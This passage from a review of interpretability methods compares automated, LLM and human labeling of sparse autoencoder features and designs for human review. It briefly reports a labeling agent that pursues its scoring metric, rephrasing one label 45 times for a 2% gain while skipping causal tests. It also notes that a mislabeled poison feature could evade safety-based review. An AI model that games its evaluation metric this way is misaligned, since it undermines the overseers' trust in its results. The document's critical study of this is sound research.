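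Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent also revises its labels, up to four times. It scores each version on seven measures, using 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and GPT-4o mini's original label ranked first for 36% of features, compared with an expected 20%. These rates don't show that revising helps. With GPT-4o mini, the process costs $0.006 per feature instead of $0.0002, or about $200,000 instead of $7,000 for 34 million features.

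Parkhamchuk and Payne built a similar agent and compared it with human experts and with Delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released. The experts used Neuronpedia, tried their own prompts, and changed features' activity to see the effect on the output. The table shows average scores for 27 features. The overall score also includes a score based on embeddings.

| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Overall |
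|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were better and that the scorer couldn't use them. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. For another feature, the expert worked out that it predicts a word related to applications. That label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. However, the experts wrote their labels to meet the project's own standards, so the project's view of their quality isn't independent. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by a person scored about the same as those from language models.

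A pipeline that keeps whichever label scores higher would discard almost all of these experts' work, since a human label scored highest for only one of the 27 features. Relying on the score also limited the agent, which could test how features affect the output but rarely did because that didn't raise its score. On one feature, it tried rephrasing the label 45 times in pursuit of a 2% improvement. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, running the agent on 34 million features would cost at least $13 million.

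Meng and colleagues tried to label features without using examples that activate them. They inserted a feature's direction into the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B and trained the model to write the label. After training on 48,000 labeled features, its labels matched the existing ones for 52–56% of new features sampled from the whole SAE, and for 80.5% of low-numbered ones. It also worked on the 65,000-feature SAE for the same layer without further training. These tests covered only features whose existing labels had passed a quality filter run by another language model. The judge also counted a broader or narrower label as a match, so "mistakes of any kind" would match "errors in code".

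This approach may help extend human labels. Training on only 1,500 features gave 36–41% agreement on the broad samples and 74% on low-numbered features. A person could write 1,500 labels in 50 hours, at two minutes each. The experiment used only automatic training labels, so it is unknown whether careful human labels would work better.

### Language models as judges of relevance

A language model can also replace the person in SHIFT who decides which features are irrelevant to a task. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this. For each feature, the model was given five passages and the five tokens the feature most promotes, and it rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature was connected to concepts such as gender and profession.

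The researchers labeled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where Claude disagreed with them. After that, Cohen's kappa between their labels and Claude's was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These figures are probably optimistic if they were measured on the same 60 examples. Claude often gave a 0 to features related to a concept, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a connection.

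This moderate agreement was good enough for comparing SAEs. The SAEs' scores with Claude's judgments correlated at 0.81 with their scores without them, so the judge had limited influence on the comparison. Each decision would matter much more to someone repairing a classifier for real use, because wrongly removing a feature could take away information the classifier needs.

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, used a language model to edit CLIP. They split the weights of its attention heads, the parts that move information between regions of an image, into separate directions and described each one with a few concepts. GPT-5 mini then picked the directions related to backgrounds, and the researchers removed them. They tested the edited model on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which birds appear against the wrong backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 73.5%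 to 82.7% overall and from 47.9% to 70.6% for the worst-performing group. Removing the same number of directions at random slightly lowered both figures.

A person would need about 55 hours to judge the 4,096 such directions in the last four layers, so the language model saves a lot of work. Gentile and colleagues don't compare its choices with a person's. In both studies, the researchers also knew in advance what the shortcut was. Deciding whether a cue is a shortcut can be harder than recognizing the cue, as with the flame in photographs of matchsticks.

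### Whether a model may stand in for annotators

Agreement of 0.58 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with the people it would replace:

1. Several people and the model label the same items.
2. The test sets one person aside and measures how well that person's answers match the remaining people's, and how well the model's do.
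3. A paired t-test checks whether the model does better than that person, after an allowance for the fact that it costs less.
4. The test repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of comparisons.
5. The model may replace the annotators if it beats at least half of them.

With three annotators, the model therefore has to outperform two of them. The method needs annotators who have labeled the same items, and crowdsourcing projects often don't have them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It tests whether agreement within a panel of people and the model is more than a small margin below agreement within an all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough.

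Both tests use agreement with people as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that people and the model share. Passing also means little if people barely agree among themselves, which is why *AltRA-Test* recommends always reporting human agreement alongside the result. The test is fair only if the annotators haven't seen the model's answers, because seeing them makes people more likely to agree.

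For features, the choice of test items matters as much as their number. In the proportions that Meng and colleagues found, 100 random features would include about 78 with no coherent pattern and only 11 with a coherent pattern and a wrong label. A model that recognized noise as well as people do could pass even if it approved most of the wrong labels. Finding 100 features with coherent patterns and wrong labels would take a random sample of about 900. Three annotators would need about 36 hours in total, which is manageable because the work doesn't grow with the size of the SAE. Planting wrong labels would be quicker, provided they were as hard to spot as real ones.

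### Deciding which cases go back to people

Barez and colleagues propose dividing the work on large models between people and software. People decide what counts as a valid explanation or a worrying finding. Software applies those criteria to every feature, ranks the features, writes the labels and runs consistency checks. People then review the ranking, audit a sample of the labels, investigate failures and decide what the results mean. Certain cases always go to a person, such as features that may be involved in safety-relevant behavior or whose labels change when a different model writes them.

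Barez and colleagues propose this but report no experiment that tests it. Other studies support parts of it. The comparison in *C²R* showed that language models can apply a given label to passages much as people do. The case of the agent that used 45 attempts on rephrasing is a good argument for having people set the criteria and revise them when software starts to exploit them. Barez and colleagues also propose that auditors not know whether a label came from the random sample, a warning or an earlier check, and the experiments on anchoring support this.

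The rules for sending cases back to people have less support. Inconsistent labels are a sensible warning sign, but they could flag most of the features in a Gemma Scope 2 SAE. Reviewing every feature without a coherent pattern in the 262,000-feature SAE would mean about 203,000 cases, or 2,700 hours of work. It would be better to mark these features automatically as unexplained and have people check a sample. A rule based on safety-relevant labels has the opposite problem, because it would miss a poison feature mislabeled "cooking ingredients". Selecting features by their effect on the model's output, or by their activity on dangerous prompts, would avoid relying on the label.

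Any rule with a fixed threshold also creates more work as the model grows. Sending 1% of features to people means 164 features for the SAE in the DECODE test but 340,000 for the largest SAE. A team with 100 hours could instead review the 7,500 highest-ranked cases, or fewer if it wants time to check a random sample of unflagged features. Without those checks, it can't tell how many problems the rules miss. A direct test would be to split the same number of expert hours between flagged and random features in different ways and compare how many important errors each split finds.

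### Counting neurons instead

The number of things to check also depends on the unit being studied. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando see growing support for studying neurons directly, without an SAE. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, so it may need two labels. For example, one of the four quotation-mark neurons was positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones.

If most neurons turned out to be understandable, there would be far fewer units to label than with an SAE. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 28,672 units if positive and negative activity are counted separately. An SAE that Paulo and colleagues labeled for the same model has about 262,000 features per layer, nine times as many. The neurons in all 32 layers would give about 918,000 units, which would take six working years to label at 0.8 minutes each. That is still too much for one person,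 but the labels would last longer, because the model's design fixes the number of neurons, whereas a newly trained SAE has new features that need their own labels.

Earlier results are less encouraging, since Templeton and colleagues and Marks and colleagues both found neurons harder to interpret than SAE features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent had some success, labeling 14 neurons with an average accuracy of 75%, but in a model trained to have unusually few connections. One person could do a blind check of 200 random neurons from an ordinary model, judged to the same standard as 200 SAE features from the same layer, in less than six hours.
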